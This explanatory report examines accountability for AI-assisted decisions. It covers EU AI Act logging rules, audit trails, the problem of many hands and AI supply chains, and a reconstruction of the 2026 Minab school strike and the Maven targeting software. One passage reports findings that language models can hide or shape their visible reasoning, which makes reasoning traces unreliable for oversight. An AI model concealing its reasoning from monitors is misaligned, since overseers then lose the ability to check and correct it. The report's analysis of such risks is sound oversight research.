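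Articles 19 and 26 divide the custody of the logs. The provider keeps those under its control, and so does the deployer. Each must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, data protection law in particular, provides otherwise. If the benefits software runs on the company's servers, the company will probably hold the log of Mr Odell's score. An investigator who started work in November might find that the company had deleted it, and the two sides could then argue about whether six months was long enough for a decision that people can appeal. (What a court may infer from a missing log is a question of liability law.)

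Other information belongs in the technical documentation, which the provider must keep for ten years after putting the system on the market. *From Principles to Practice* lists its main contents as the system's capabilities and limits, algorithms, data, training and testing, and risk management. The Act also requires the rationale for key design choices, along with test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. This would cover the engineer's rule but not necessarily the office's threshold, because the office is a deployer, and nothing in Articles 12, 19 or 26 expressly requires a deployer to record who chose a setting like 0.8 or why. For accountability, this seems to be the largest omission.

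None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Type of high-risk system | Logging duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as benefits, hiring and credit scoring (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
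| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems already on the market and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Under the exemption for existing systems, a provider that lawfully sold one unit of a particular type and model before the deadline can keep selling others without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. A regulator who suspects that a series of updates amounts to a significant change needs a history of those updates to check, but a provider that considers itself exempt has no duty under the Act to keep one.

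The 2026 amendments also allow the Commission to limit certain requirements, including those in Articles 12 and 19, for AI in some regulated products, where the laws on those products offer equivalent protection. Machinery moves largely to its own regulation, which the Commission must amend by 2 August 2028 to reflect the Act's requirements, including the duty to keep logs.

By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated since its publication. The others were still in development, so companies have little official detail on how much logging is enough.

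The rules on who can see the records are separate from those on who must keep them. The amended Act lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, obtain documentation through the national market regulator, which must request it from the provider or deployer if necessary. Articles 12, 19 and 26 give Mr Odell no right to read the log. The Act also excludes systems built solely for military purposes, so the inquiry into the farm truck strike would depend on whatever logs the army's rules required.

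### Events are easier to record than reasons

The investigator learned why the head of the office chose 0.8 only because the approval form had a space for reasons. People often fill in such a space after they have decided, and they know others may read it. "Workload within the staff available" may have been the real reason, or the most respectable of several. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* also notes that a trail can establish the order of events without showing that one caused another. The bank in its mortgage example would still have to interview its staff. Measuring how much each step contributed to an outcome requires causal analysis as well as a log.

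Language models appear to avoid this problem, since many of them write out their reasoning before they answer. If the benefits office replaced its scoring software with such a model, the model could produce a page of reasoning about each claim and then recommend a decision. The page would be detailed and dated, so the office might be tempted to file it as the explanation for a refusal.

Recent evidence suggests that a model's visible reasoning would be an unreliable record. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. A page of reasoning about Mr Odell's rent and savings could therefore omit the March deposit even if the deposit had determined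 the recommendation.

The reasoning is still worth keeping. The UK institute holds that other methods cannot yet fully replace it for oversight, and a page that did mention the deposit would give investigators a useful lead. But better evidence about Mr Odell's refusal would come from a test like the one in step 5, in which the company changes the deposit, reruns the model several times and sees whether the recommendation changes. The company can run that test only if someone has kept the original input and the exact version of the model.

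### Privacy, storage and secrecy

The records that make a refusal traceable are sensitive. Mr Odell's input file contains his employer, his wages and every payment into his account. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* recommends recording information about an interaction in preference to its full text, and putting hashes or redacted summaries in the main log, with pointers to fuller records that fewer people can open. This limits what employees can read, but a hash cannot restore a deleted file. If the company erases the bank data after three months and keeps only the hash, the investigator will need a copy from Mr Odell's bank, and she can confirm that it is genuine only if it matches the original exactly.

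Hashed values can also be guessed. Someone who knows that a field contains a monthly wage can hash every plausible wage until one matches. Engineers can prevent this by hashing each wage together with a secret value, but they then have to protect the secret and make sure future investigators can obtain it.

As well as information about claimants, the log records how many minutes each caseworker spent on each file. The tribunal could use those figures to establish that four minutes was the norm, but a manager could also use them to discipline anyone who took six. The paper warns that audit logs should not become an excuse for monitoring workers and proposes that organisations also log who consults the records.

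Storage is a smaller problem for the benefits office than for a company whose model answers customers all day and can generate millions of log entries. Keeping that many entries costs money, and nobody can read them all, so auditors need software that summarises the log and flags anomalies. Someone has to decide what counts as an anomaly. Mr Odell's refusal would probably not have been flagged, because the office intended high scores to lead to refusals.

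Secrecy conflicts with traceability most sharply in military and security work. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* advises agencies to think carefully about how they provide access to audit trails, because an adversary could use them to learn how an algorithm works and attack it. A full log from the farm truck strike might show which shapes the software mistakes for a rocket launcher, and therefore how to hide a real one. The army has a good reason to withhold that log from the public. But it could give the same reason for withholding a log that showed nobody had tested the two vehicles together, so an inquiry needs the power to demand the log and members cleared to read it.

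## When many people contribute: the problem of many hands

An inquiry may obtain every log it requests, identify thirty contributors, and still be unable to determine who was responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He argued that so many officials contribute in so many ways to a government's decisions that it is hard "even in principle" to identify who is morally responsible for the results. If he is right, better records will not always be enough to identify who is responsible.

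### Blaming the top, or blaming everyone

Thompson thinks the common response of blaming whoever stands highest in the hierarchy usually achieves little. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014) he describes a ritual in which a leader "takes responsibility", suffers few consequences and thereby cuts the search short. The city council made this mistake in Mr Odell's case when it accepted a resignation and never learned about the holiday pay. Blaming the leader can also be unfair, since the leader may have had no way to prevent what happened.

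Another answer is to blame the organisation as a whole. Thompson accepts fining organisations but thinks individuals should be held responsible too. If only the organisation is responsible, its members are either all equally to blame or all excused, so an engineer who protested is judged the same as the manager who overruled her. Members will also bear much of any penalty, whether or not anyone has asked what they did.

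He prefers to judge each person by ordinary moral standards. People are responsible for an outcome insofar as they helped cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, shows how far these standards reach once an inquiry stops accepting weak excuses:

- "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If this excuses one official, it excuses each possible replacement in turn, and nobody is left.
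- "I didn't know." Executives need not have foreseen the particular mistake. It is enough that they should have expected mistakes of that kind, for example because staff were under pressure to finish quickly.
- "I had no choice." Officials usually mean that they disliked all their options. An inquiry can still ask which options they had.

The head of the benefits office could not have predicted Mr Odell's holiday pay, but could have predicted that a four-minute review would miss things. Thompson also advises describing outcomes narrowly. For example, perhaps nobody caused all the environmental damage from an oil spill, but particular people skipped the usual safety precautions on the well.

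Even so, he accepts that this approach has limits. After an inquiry has blamed everyone it fairly can, the harm may still be far greater than their individual failings combined.

### Four barriers, in 1996 and now

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in *Accountability in a computerized society* (1996), where she listed it as one of four barriers to accountability. In 2022 she returned to the list with A. Feder Cooper and two other co-authors in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* to examine what machine learning has changed.

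| Barrier | In 1996 | What machine learning adds |
|---|---|---|
| Many hands | Several teams, borrowed software and hardware all contribute to one system | Ready-made models that are already the work of many hands |
| "Bugs" | Developers treat errors as a fact of nature | Statistical errors that really are part of the method |
| The computer as scapegoat | Blame moves to the machine along with the task | Appeals to a guaranteed error rate, or to chance |
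| Ownership without liability | Companies keep their property rights and disclaim harm in the licence | Trade secrets that keep auditors out, and blame passed to users |

The barriers reinforce one another. Suppose a system for detecting skin cancer is right 94 per cent of the time, as its developers promised, but misses one patient's tumour. The developers can say the system is performing as expected. If the patient objects that an average does not excuse the error in her case, they can call it a bug, and if she rejects that too, they can return to the average. Both replies leave out that people decided 94 per cent was good enough, and decided what should happen to patients in the other 6 per cent.

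*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* is fairly hopeful about the problem of many hands. Many computer scientists treated discrimination by algorithms as a fault that developers must look for and correct, rather than dismissing it as another unavoidable bug. The paper also considers tracing harm back through a ready-made model a solvable technical problem, and recommends an audit at each stage of development so that investigators can connect a harm to the stage that produced it.

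### What better records can solve

The phrase "many hands" covers several situations, and good records do not help equally with all of them.

Sometimes nobody knows who did what. For example, a company may have overwritten its old model, or an office may have logged the technician who typed a threshold but not the manager who chose it. Better records largely solve this problem.

In other cases the records name everyone, but each contribution is small. Suppose caseworkers once had twelve minutes per file, and eight successive managers each cut one minute. The log lists every cut with its date and reason. No single cut turned a real review into a formality, as each manager could truthfully say. The records still help somewhat, because they may show that later managers knew how much time their predecessors had already cut. Methods also exist for quantifying each contribution, but quantifying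 them does not settle whether eight small faults add up to a large one.

Records help least when each person acted acceptably but their actions combined to cause harm. In a hypothetical hospital, the emergency department uses software to score patients for urgency, and a doctor immediately sees anyone who scores above 70. The software scores patients over 75 years old about ten points too high, so some of them are seen before younger patients who are sicker. An engineer at the software company writes a correction that subtracts ten points. An analyst at the hospital, responding to nurses' complaints about the same problem, adds a local rule that also subtracts ten points. Each tests their change on the system without the other's change, and it works. Both changes go live on the same night, and the software then scores these older patients about ten points too low.

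On Monday an 80-year-old woman arrives with internal bleeding. Her uncorrected score would be 85.

| | Hospital subtracts 10 | Hospital changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Company subtracts 10** | 65: she waits | 75: correct score, seen at once |
| **Company changes nothing** | 75: correct score, seen at once | 85: seen at once, perhaps ahead of someone sicker |

She waits three hours and dies. The change logs show the cause within minutes, along with names, reasons and test results. But the two people involved were competent, and each fixed a real fault. Neither organisation's contract required it to announce such a small change.

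### Can a group decision leave nobody responsible?

Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees use the term "responsibility void" for cases where several people's actions lead to an outcome for which none of them is responsible. In *Voids or Fragmentation*, they set three conditions for holding someone responsible. The person must be capable of acting on intentions and telling right from wrong. The person's action must have been a cause, which they define, as Porter and colleagues do, as a necessary element of a set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. The person must also have had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to the outcome.

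In the simplest example, two friends agree to meet but forget to say where. There are two equally likely places, and each friend picks a different one. Neither had an option with a better chance of success, so neither is responsible for the missed meeting.

The same test applies to the hospital case. Say the analyst thought there was a 5 per cent chance that the company was making the same correction. If she subtracts the points, she has a 5 per cent risk of contributing to a wrong score, because the score will be wrong only if the company subtracts them too. If she does nothing, the risk is 95 per cent, because the score stays wrong unless the company acts. The engineer can reason the same way. Both chose the option least likely to contribute to a wrong score, so neither is responsible for the score being wrong.

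The verdict changes if the inquiry asks who is responsible for the score being too *low*. Doing nothing could not have contributed to that, so each had a safer option. But doing nothing also meant leaving a known fault that was harming other patients. Braham and van Hees assume for simplicity that every alternative is reasonable, which a real inquiry could not do. The verdict therefore depends largely on how the inquiry words its question and what it thinks the analyst could reasonably have left undone.

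The philosopher Philip Pettit has argued that responsibility voids can also arise in committees. Suppose a three-person board approves an AI system if a majority finds it safe, a majority finds it fair and a majority finds it lawful. One member thinks it unsafe, another thinks it unfair and the third thinks it unlawful, but each is satisfied on the other two points, so every test passes by two votes to one. The board has approved a system that all three members would have rejected, and Pettit concludes that none of them can be held responsible. Braham and van Hees disagree because any member could have blocked approval by voting against the system on a test they believed it had passed. In their view, there is a void only if such tactical voting is morally impermissible. But it would be odd to run an approval board on the assumption that its reviewers will misreport their findings, and a final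 vote on the whole system would be a better remedy.

Their main result concerns what any decision procedure can guarantee. One might want each feature of an outcome to have someone responsible for it, so that there are no voids, and everyone who is responsible to be responsible for the same features, so that responsibility is not fragmented. As an example of fragmentation, a hiring committee ties between two theorists, Alice and Ben, and an econometrician, Charlie, and the chair's vote decides for Ben. The member who voted for Alice is responsible for the committee hiring a theorist but not for its hiring a man, and the reverse is true of the member who voted for Charlie.

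Braham and van Hees prove that, with three or more possible outcomes, only a dictatorship can rule out both voids and fragmentation. A dictator here is one person who can force any outcome, whatever the others do. They consider dictatorship undesirable and voids worse than fragmentation, so they recommend accepting fragmentation.

The theorem shows that a void or fragmentation could occur in any shared procedure, not that either is likely. It counts even trivial features of an outcome and leaves out the responsibility of groups as such. An inquiry into an AI-enabled system can still follow Thompson's advice to describe outcomes narrowly. The data engineer can then answer for the income rule, and the head of the benefits office for the threshold, without either answering for everything that happened to Mr Odell.

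### How far along the chain can anyone see?

Nissenbaum wrote mainly about software that one organisation put together, even if it borrowed some parts. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that this account is out of date. Companies now rent AI capabilities that other organisations continue to host and control. An outcome results from several organisations passing data to one another, possibly without any one of them having chosen to work with all the others.

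One example from Cobbe and colleagues is exam-monitoring software, sold to universities, that repackages Amazon's facial recognition. Suppose the software fails to match a student's face and locks her out of an exam. The university knows that the software rejected her. The monitoring company knows what result Amazon returned, but not how the model produced it. Amazon received an image, returned a result and billed for it. According to Cobbe and colleagues, providers like Amazon typically make few if any checks on who their customers are or what they intend. The people who collected and labelled the training images have probably never heard of the university.

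Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what each party can see of the chain. An organisation may understand little about others only one or two steps away in the chain. The chain also keeps changing as companies switch suppliers and update their services, so the chain that produced a decision may no longer exist by the time someone appeals it. Because a few large providers serve millions of customers, a fault in one of their models can turn up in many chains at once.

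The problem of many hands is easier to deal with inside one organisation, because someone has the authority to require the others to account for their work. The head of the benefits office can order staff to explain what they did. The university has no such power over Amazon, and may not have a contract with it.

System prompts, the standing instructions that tell a language model how to behave, add another layer that outsiders cannot see. *Position is Power* (2025), a study of bias in language models, examines these prompts. Every organisation in the chain can add its own instructions, and each can see only what it added. A tutoring company could write harmless instructions that combine badly with its supplier's, and neither company would be able to see the full text.

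*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives several reasons why a risk may stay hidden from the final user: a supplier may keep it confidential, a supplier may not realise that it has created the risk, or the risk may arise only when different suppliers' technologies interact. Requiring suppliers to disclose what they know would reveal the confidential risks, but not those from an interaction that nobody has tested, which was the hospital's problem.

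Researchers still know more about these chains in theory than in practice. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds that the relationships between the organisations are relatively poorly documented. In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of the people and organisations with a stake in such chains, Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues report few common standards and little robust record-keeping. Each participant can plausibly pass the blame along, which creates what the study calls a "nobody's fault" environment.

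### What developers think is their job

People can pass the blame along without being cynical. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI, including company employees, university researchers and open-source contributors. The developers readily acknowledged that AI systems cause harm, but they almost always thought someone else in the supply chain should deal with it.

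Widder and Nafus connect this attitude to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts that people can work on without knowing how the other parts function. Programmers have good reason to work this way, since no one can keep a large system in mind at once. But programmers who are used to ignoring what lies outside their own module can also come to ignore the people the finished product affects.

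The developers' views varied with their position in the chain. Near the start, a researcher who had found a general way to optimise models saw no concerns beyond the ways people can abuse any machine learning. Another developer near the start compared himself to a manufacturer of pipe-making machines whose customer uses them to make gun barrels: "I didn't make the gun." In the middle, an engineer who assembled translation demos from existing components said he did not take full responsibility for the framework he used. He did not consider bias in the translations his concern either, and placed final responsibility with the client who would deploy the service. Nearer the end, a technical lead at a company making virtual-reality software for the defence industry could see its uses quite clearly, and his company vetted its customers. Yet he welcomed programme managers as a buffer because they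 let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

Developers did worry about harm when their own or their company's reputation was at stake, or when company culture encouraged them to care about users.

The sample is small, all but one of the participants were men, and Widder and Nafus recruited some of them through existing contacts. The interviews also took place before ChatGPT made general-purpose chatbots a consumer product, and the developers of such chatbots are much closer to their users. The study therefore cannot show how common these attitudes are today. But it makes it more believable that people can leave a gap in responsibility without anyone trying to avoid blame. Better logs would have recorded the translation engineer's choices accurately, but he would still have thought that bias was somebody else's problem.

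### Named owners, shared responsibility and repair

If gaps open because everyone expects someone else to act, an obvious solution is to give the job to a named person. *What's my role?* (2024) proposes modelling who is responsible for what in a safety-critical AI system while developers are still building it. The hospital could appoint someone to approve every change to the urgency scores, whether by the company or its own staff. That person would have spotted two identical corrections on the same night.

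Thompson favours something similar, which he calls prospective design responsibility. After a failure, an organisation appoints overseers who must watch for structural faults and correct them or recommend corrections. If they neglect this, it will be clear who is to blame for the next failure, even if many people contribute to it. He concedes that it is ironic to solve a problem of many hands by adding more hands. He also notes that overseers need to be independent, but get much of the information they need from friendly colleagues inside the organisation. A named owner also needs the power to stop a change, or they will just be a convenient person to blame.

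A new appointment doesn't give the dead woman's family anything either, which is why collective responsibility is attractive. *Are Individualist Accounts of Collective Responsibility Morally Deficient?* reports Pettit's warning that there will be a "deficit in the accounting books" if only individuals can be responsible. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, mentions the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill as a possible example, because the individuals' combined responsibility seems to fall short of the harm. If a collective can also be responsible, the hospital can owe the family an apology and compensation even if its analyst did nothing wrong.

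That works for a hospital, which has a board, a budget and a way of making decisions. A supply chain has none of these and cannot apologize to the student locked out of her exam, so someone has to divide the responsibility among its members. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* suggests dividing it by what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. Amazon controls the model, the monitoring company chose to use it for exams, and the university could have let a human supervisor override it. These criteria are sensible, but applying them requires information that the accountability horizon hides.

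An investigator has less to establish when assigning a duty to repair, which falls on whoever can fix the fault, whether or not they caused it. But organisations may use repair to avoid judgement. Thompson makes this criticism of the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001, which deliberately declined to assign individual blame. It attributed the disaster partly to a "failure of imagination" and wrote that "information was not shared", without making clear who had failed to share it, so readers could not tell which jobs needed redesigning. The commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill did better in this respect, tracing the blowout to a series of identifiable mistakes.

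So repair depends on finding out what individuals did, even when none of them deserves blame. These findings can also change who deserves blame later. After the first death, the hospital's directors could plausibly say that nobody had foreseen that two corrections would conflict. If they appoint no one to coordinate changes and it happens again a year later, they will no longer have that excuse.

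## The 2026 strike on a school in Minab, traced decision by decision

A missile strike destroyed a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026. Nobody outside the US military has had the full access to files that the investigator in Mr Odell's case had. Journalists and researchers have still pieced together a chain of decisions that goes back about ten years, mostly without the military's records.

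### The strike and the death toll

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school was in the same walled compound as a base of the Revolutionary Guard, the Iranian force that reports to the supreme leader. According to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), the building had once belonged to the base and became a separate, fenced-off school more than a decade ago. On the first morning of the US and Israeli war against Iran, staff heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and phoned parents to ask them to collect their children early. The strike came at about 10:45, according to a provincial governor cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

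There is no agreed count of the dead, partly because Iran shut down the internet that day and kept most foreign journalists out. Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts, has identified 157 victims, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and estimates between 157 and 168 deaths. Its figures have the firmest basis because the group matched them to names. Iranian state media give a figure of 168, which the Associated Press reports as the total, but CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* reports that state media counted at least 168 children, plus 14 teachers. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, Reuters, 2026) reports that Iranian officials put the toll at more than 175 children and teachers. A representative of Iran's teachers' unions told TIME (2026) that some 175 people had died, at least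 108 of them children.

The evidence points to US forces, but the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us." Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial military inquiry had found US forces likely responsible. Just Security, an American law and policy site, describes video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the neighbouring naval facility on the day of the school strike, and missile fragments that experts considered consistent with a Tomahawk. The United States is the only country in the war known to operate that missile.

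### The reported chain

The US government has published no findings on the cause. The table therefore relies on accounts from officials, most of whom spoke anonymously, and on a few inferences, marked "presumably".

| Reported link | Who decided | What record existed | Who could have seen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site stayed on file as military | The Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees the target database | Satellite images of the fence and new entrance; the school's website | Anyone who looked online |
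| A 2019 note about the change never reached the database | An analyst chose where to enter it; unnamed officials left the systems unconnected | The note itself, in a separate intelligence tool | Presumably that tool's users |
| Commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence | Senior commanders, unnamed | Alerts in the software for developing targets | Those commanders, and presumably their staff |
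| The military cut its civilian-harm staff | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth | Presumably staffing orders; lists of protected sites known to be out of date | Pentagon leaders |
| US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in a day, using Maven | The leaders who ordered the assault, and Central Command, which directed it | Target files, and presumably Maven's logs | Central Command |

### An old entry and a note in the wrong place

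Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base as one compound, and images from 2016 show a fence and a separate entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The American entry for the site did not change. Two sources told CNN in March that Central Command had set the coordinates using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

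Old entries were not unusual. Drawing on a Los Angeles Times investigation, The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a central database from the 1980s that still depends heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years late. Some target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was ten or twenty years old. The US Government Accountability Office flagged the system's deficiencies in 2020.

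According to press reports repeated in a letter that 25 senators signed in July (U.S. Senate, 2026), an analyst noted in 2019 that the naval facility in Minab appeared to have become a school. But the analyst entered the note in a tool that was not connected to the database the military uses to develop targets. Staff reviewed the site several more times in later years, and nobody updated the entry.

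Accounts differ over what happened to the note. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Tim Kaine asks why the department ignored the analyst's concerns (Kaine, 2026). An unnamed official told the Associated Press that the discovery was not shared widely enough across staffs and agencies. If later reviewers read the note and dismissed it, they should have to justify that, but if it never reached them, the officials who ran the two systems for years without connecting them have more to explain. A log of who had opened the note would do much to settle which happened.

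Kaine also asks what formal procedure analysts have for reporting doubts about a target. If there was none, the analyst may have done everything the job allowed. The note was correct and early, but it made no difference. Unlike a missing reference number in Mr Odell's file, which would have hampered the inquiry after the harm, the missing connection between two systems in Minab reportedly helped to cause the harm.

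### Warnings, and the people who were no longer there

The compound was probably a "deliberate target", meaning one that planners select in advance from intelligence. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials as saying that lawyers scrutinise the list of such targets and that human reviewers look at each one again in the last day or two before a strike. Commanders can also order target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone ordered vetting for Minab.

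In July, CNN's sources made the more serious allegation that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). Two of the sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets for the start of the war. If this is right, the commanders cannot say that nobody told them the data was unreliable. But the warnings were about the age of the intelligence and did not mention a school. None of these reports gives the number of targets that carried such a warning. If most targets did, commanders would have learned little from the warnings about Minab in particular, but would have had a strong reason to distrust the whole list.

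By then the military also had far fewer people whose job was to protect civilians. Hegseth had slashed the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which the Pentagon set up in 2022 at Congress's direction. Wes Bryant, who worked there, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped its work on updating "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Central Command's civilian harm team shrank from ten people to one, according to The Intercept (2026). An opinion article in ScheerPost (2026) cites a 13 May report by the Pentagon's inspector general, which found that the department had systematically failed to implement its policy on civilian harm.

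The inspector general's finding concerns the policy, however, and does not show that the cuts caused this strike. Bryant also said the no-strike list was already well known to be out of date when he worked on it. The old entry for Minab had remained through years of reviews before Hegseth took office. The cuts removed one more chance to catch the mistake, but it is uncertain whether a full team would have reviewed this building in time.

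### What Maven did, and what people expected of it

The Maven Smart System is a program built by the data company Palantir. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described it as combining radar, satellite and drone imagery, communications and other sources into a common picture of the battlefield. Maven also identified which unit was best placed to strike a target and drew up options for the attack. Albergotti adds that it can suggest targets and condense hours or days of planning into minutes.

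None of this establishes that Maven picked out the school. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven had done so, Air Force Times reports. Central Command declined to comment on whether AI had a role. According to Just Security, officials have called an error by an AI-assisted targeting system unlikely, though investigators were reportedly still considering that possibility.

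Some early coverage blamed Claude, an Anthropic language model that the military used within Maven. The Decoder repeats a claim that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon* that Claude did not draw up target lists, but that source has an obvious interest in saying so. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* also concludes that a chatbot apparently played no decisive role in choosing targets. The public evidence does not show that Claude was involved in choosing this building.

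The most specific account of Maven's role comes from a Bloomberg investigation in September, summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article openly hostile to the Trump administration. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and staff used Maven to vet targets in minutes, a process that had once taken hours. Some people at Central Command reportedly expected the software to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not do so for Minab.

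This is hard to reconcile with CNN's report that alerts about old intelligence did exist. The New Arab says the alerts were in the Pentagon's target-development platform, but does not identify that platform as Maven. The alerts may have been in other software, or they may have shown how old a file was without comparing it with newer images. Commanders may also have dismissed the alerts before the people using Maven could see them, which would make the staff's trust in the software easier to excuse and the commanders more responsible.

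Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The first claim plausibly describes the division of roles, because the military supplied the data and decided what to hit. After the strike, Palantir added features to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inaccuracies that human reviewers have missed. Erfan treats these features as fixing the gap that contributed to the strike. They suggest that such a check was technically possible, but companies often add safeguards after an accident that they had no duty to provide before it. It matters more what Palantir had told Central Command that Maven could do, and whether anyone had told the staff what it could not do. Contracts, manuals and training records would probably show this, but none have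 become public.

### Three ways to read the failure

In his March report, Albergotti blamed people. He wrote that analysts missed changes in satellite images and either overlooked public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. He argued that more AI might have prevented the strike, since even an internet search could have revealed the school. His argument about the origin of the error is good. But he wrote before the reports about bypassed warnings and about what staff expected of Maven, and he was too quick to call the suspicion of AI wrong. He also reasoned that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason for doubt, but if CNN's sources are right, the system had given them a reason.

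Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, argues in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026) that the Defense Department's process for selecting targets was deeply flawed, whatever software it contained. She compares Minab with two US strikes in Afghanistan, on a medical facility in 2015 and on misidentified civilians in 2021, in which operators read ambiguous information as confirmation that the target was legitimate. The Pentagon later adopted a plan to reduce such errors and hired about 166 people to carry it out, but the current leadership abandoned the effort. Crootof's reading explains more of the chain of decisions than Albergotti's, because it covers the unconnected databases and the staff cuts as well as the analysts' oversights. It also draws attention to people with the power to change the process.

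Crootof accepts that AI can make a bad process worse by turning bad data into bad results at "unprecedented speed and scale". That suggests a third reading, in which people made the error long before the strike, but software helped turn it into action before anyone caught it. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to control AI-enabled decisions. Bloomberg's account of hours becoming minutes also supports this reading. The main evidence against it is that staff had reviewed the Minab site repeatedly since 2019, without wartime pressure, and still left the entry unchanged, so more time would have helped only if someone had used it to look at a recent image.

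The dispute is partly about what counts as the AI. If the term means Maven's software, Albergotti may well be right that it did not cause the error. If it means the whole AI-enabled system, it also includes the old database entry and the overstretched reviewers. The headline of Erfan's article, which says the Pentagon blames AI, is misleading because the article lists "overreliance" on AI, a human failure, as one of several failures.

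### An investigation without a public account

A general from outside Central Command led the military's investigation and submitted findings in April, according to Cohen. Central Command then held on to them because, an official said, the failures went back years and needed further examination. Other sources complained that the military had never ordered a standard third-stage review, in which analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, study all the relevant imagery and intelligence after a notable strike. The official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review. This has some merit, since the agency would have been reviewing a mistake to which its own data had reportedly contributed. But Central Command also gave only a handful of officers access to the investigators' interviews, so commanders who were still ordering strikes could not learn from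 them.

Congress has tried to make the Pentagon account for the strike. In June, senators sought to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted the investigation, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). The 25 senators who wrote in July wanted the full report within a week, and Kaine asked who still had to sign it off. The Pentagon said publicly that month that the investigation was ongoing. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cites an October Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the report would not be released until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest. By contrast, after a US missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

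As of early December 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have released the report, and there is no public record of anyone being disciplined or prosecuted. Human Rights Watch (2026) has called for compensation and, where appropriate, prosecutions. On 18 November, the legal scholars Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) were still analysing US accountability under the laws of war in *The United States' Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*.

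The public evidence that an American missile hit the school is strong, and satellite images show that the building had been separate from the base for about ten years. Several news organisations agree that outdated target data contributed, although they may have relied on some of the same officials. But apart from connecting Hegseth to the staff cuts, no published account ties the remaining steps to named people. It is still unknown who, if anyone, read the 2019 note, which commanders bypassed the warnings, whether one of those warnings was attached to this building, and what Maven showed the person who approved the strike.

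Investigators could probably answer most of these questions from the military's logs, but the logs would not show how much each decision mattered. The harm might have been avoided if the note had reached the database, or if the commanders had heeded the later warnings even with the note lost.

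## Measuring how much each decision contributed to an outcome

To decide whether the misplaced note of 2019 contributed to the Minab strike, a lawyer would ask whether the missile would still have hit the school if the analyst had entered the note in the right database. This is the but-for test: a decision caused a harm if the harm would not have happened but for that decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, it is by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in English-speaking legal systems. (Courts then ask separately whether the link is close enough for liability, under the name "proximate cause".)

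The test is popular because it checks whether the person made any difference. It becomes unreliable when the same harm could have happened in more than one way.

### Where the but-for test fails

| Case | But-for test | What courts usually decide |
|---|---|---|
| Two fires merge and burn down a house. Either was big enough to do it alone. | Neither fire was a cause | Both people who carelessly started them are liable |
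| One fire burns down a house just before a second fire arrives | Neither fire was a cause | Only the person who started the first is liable |
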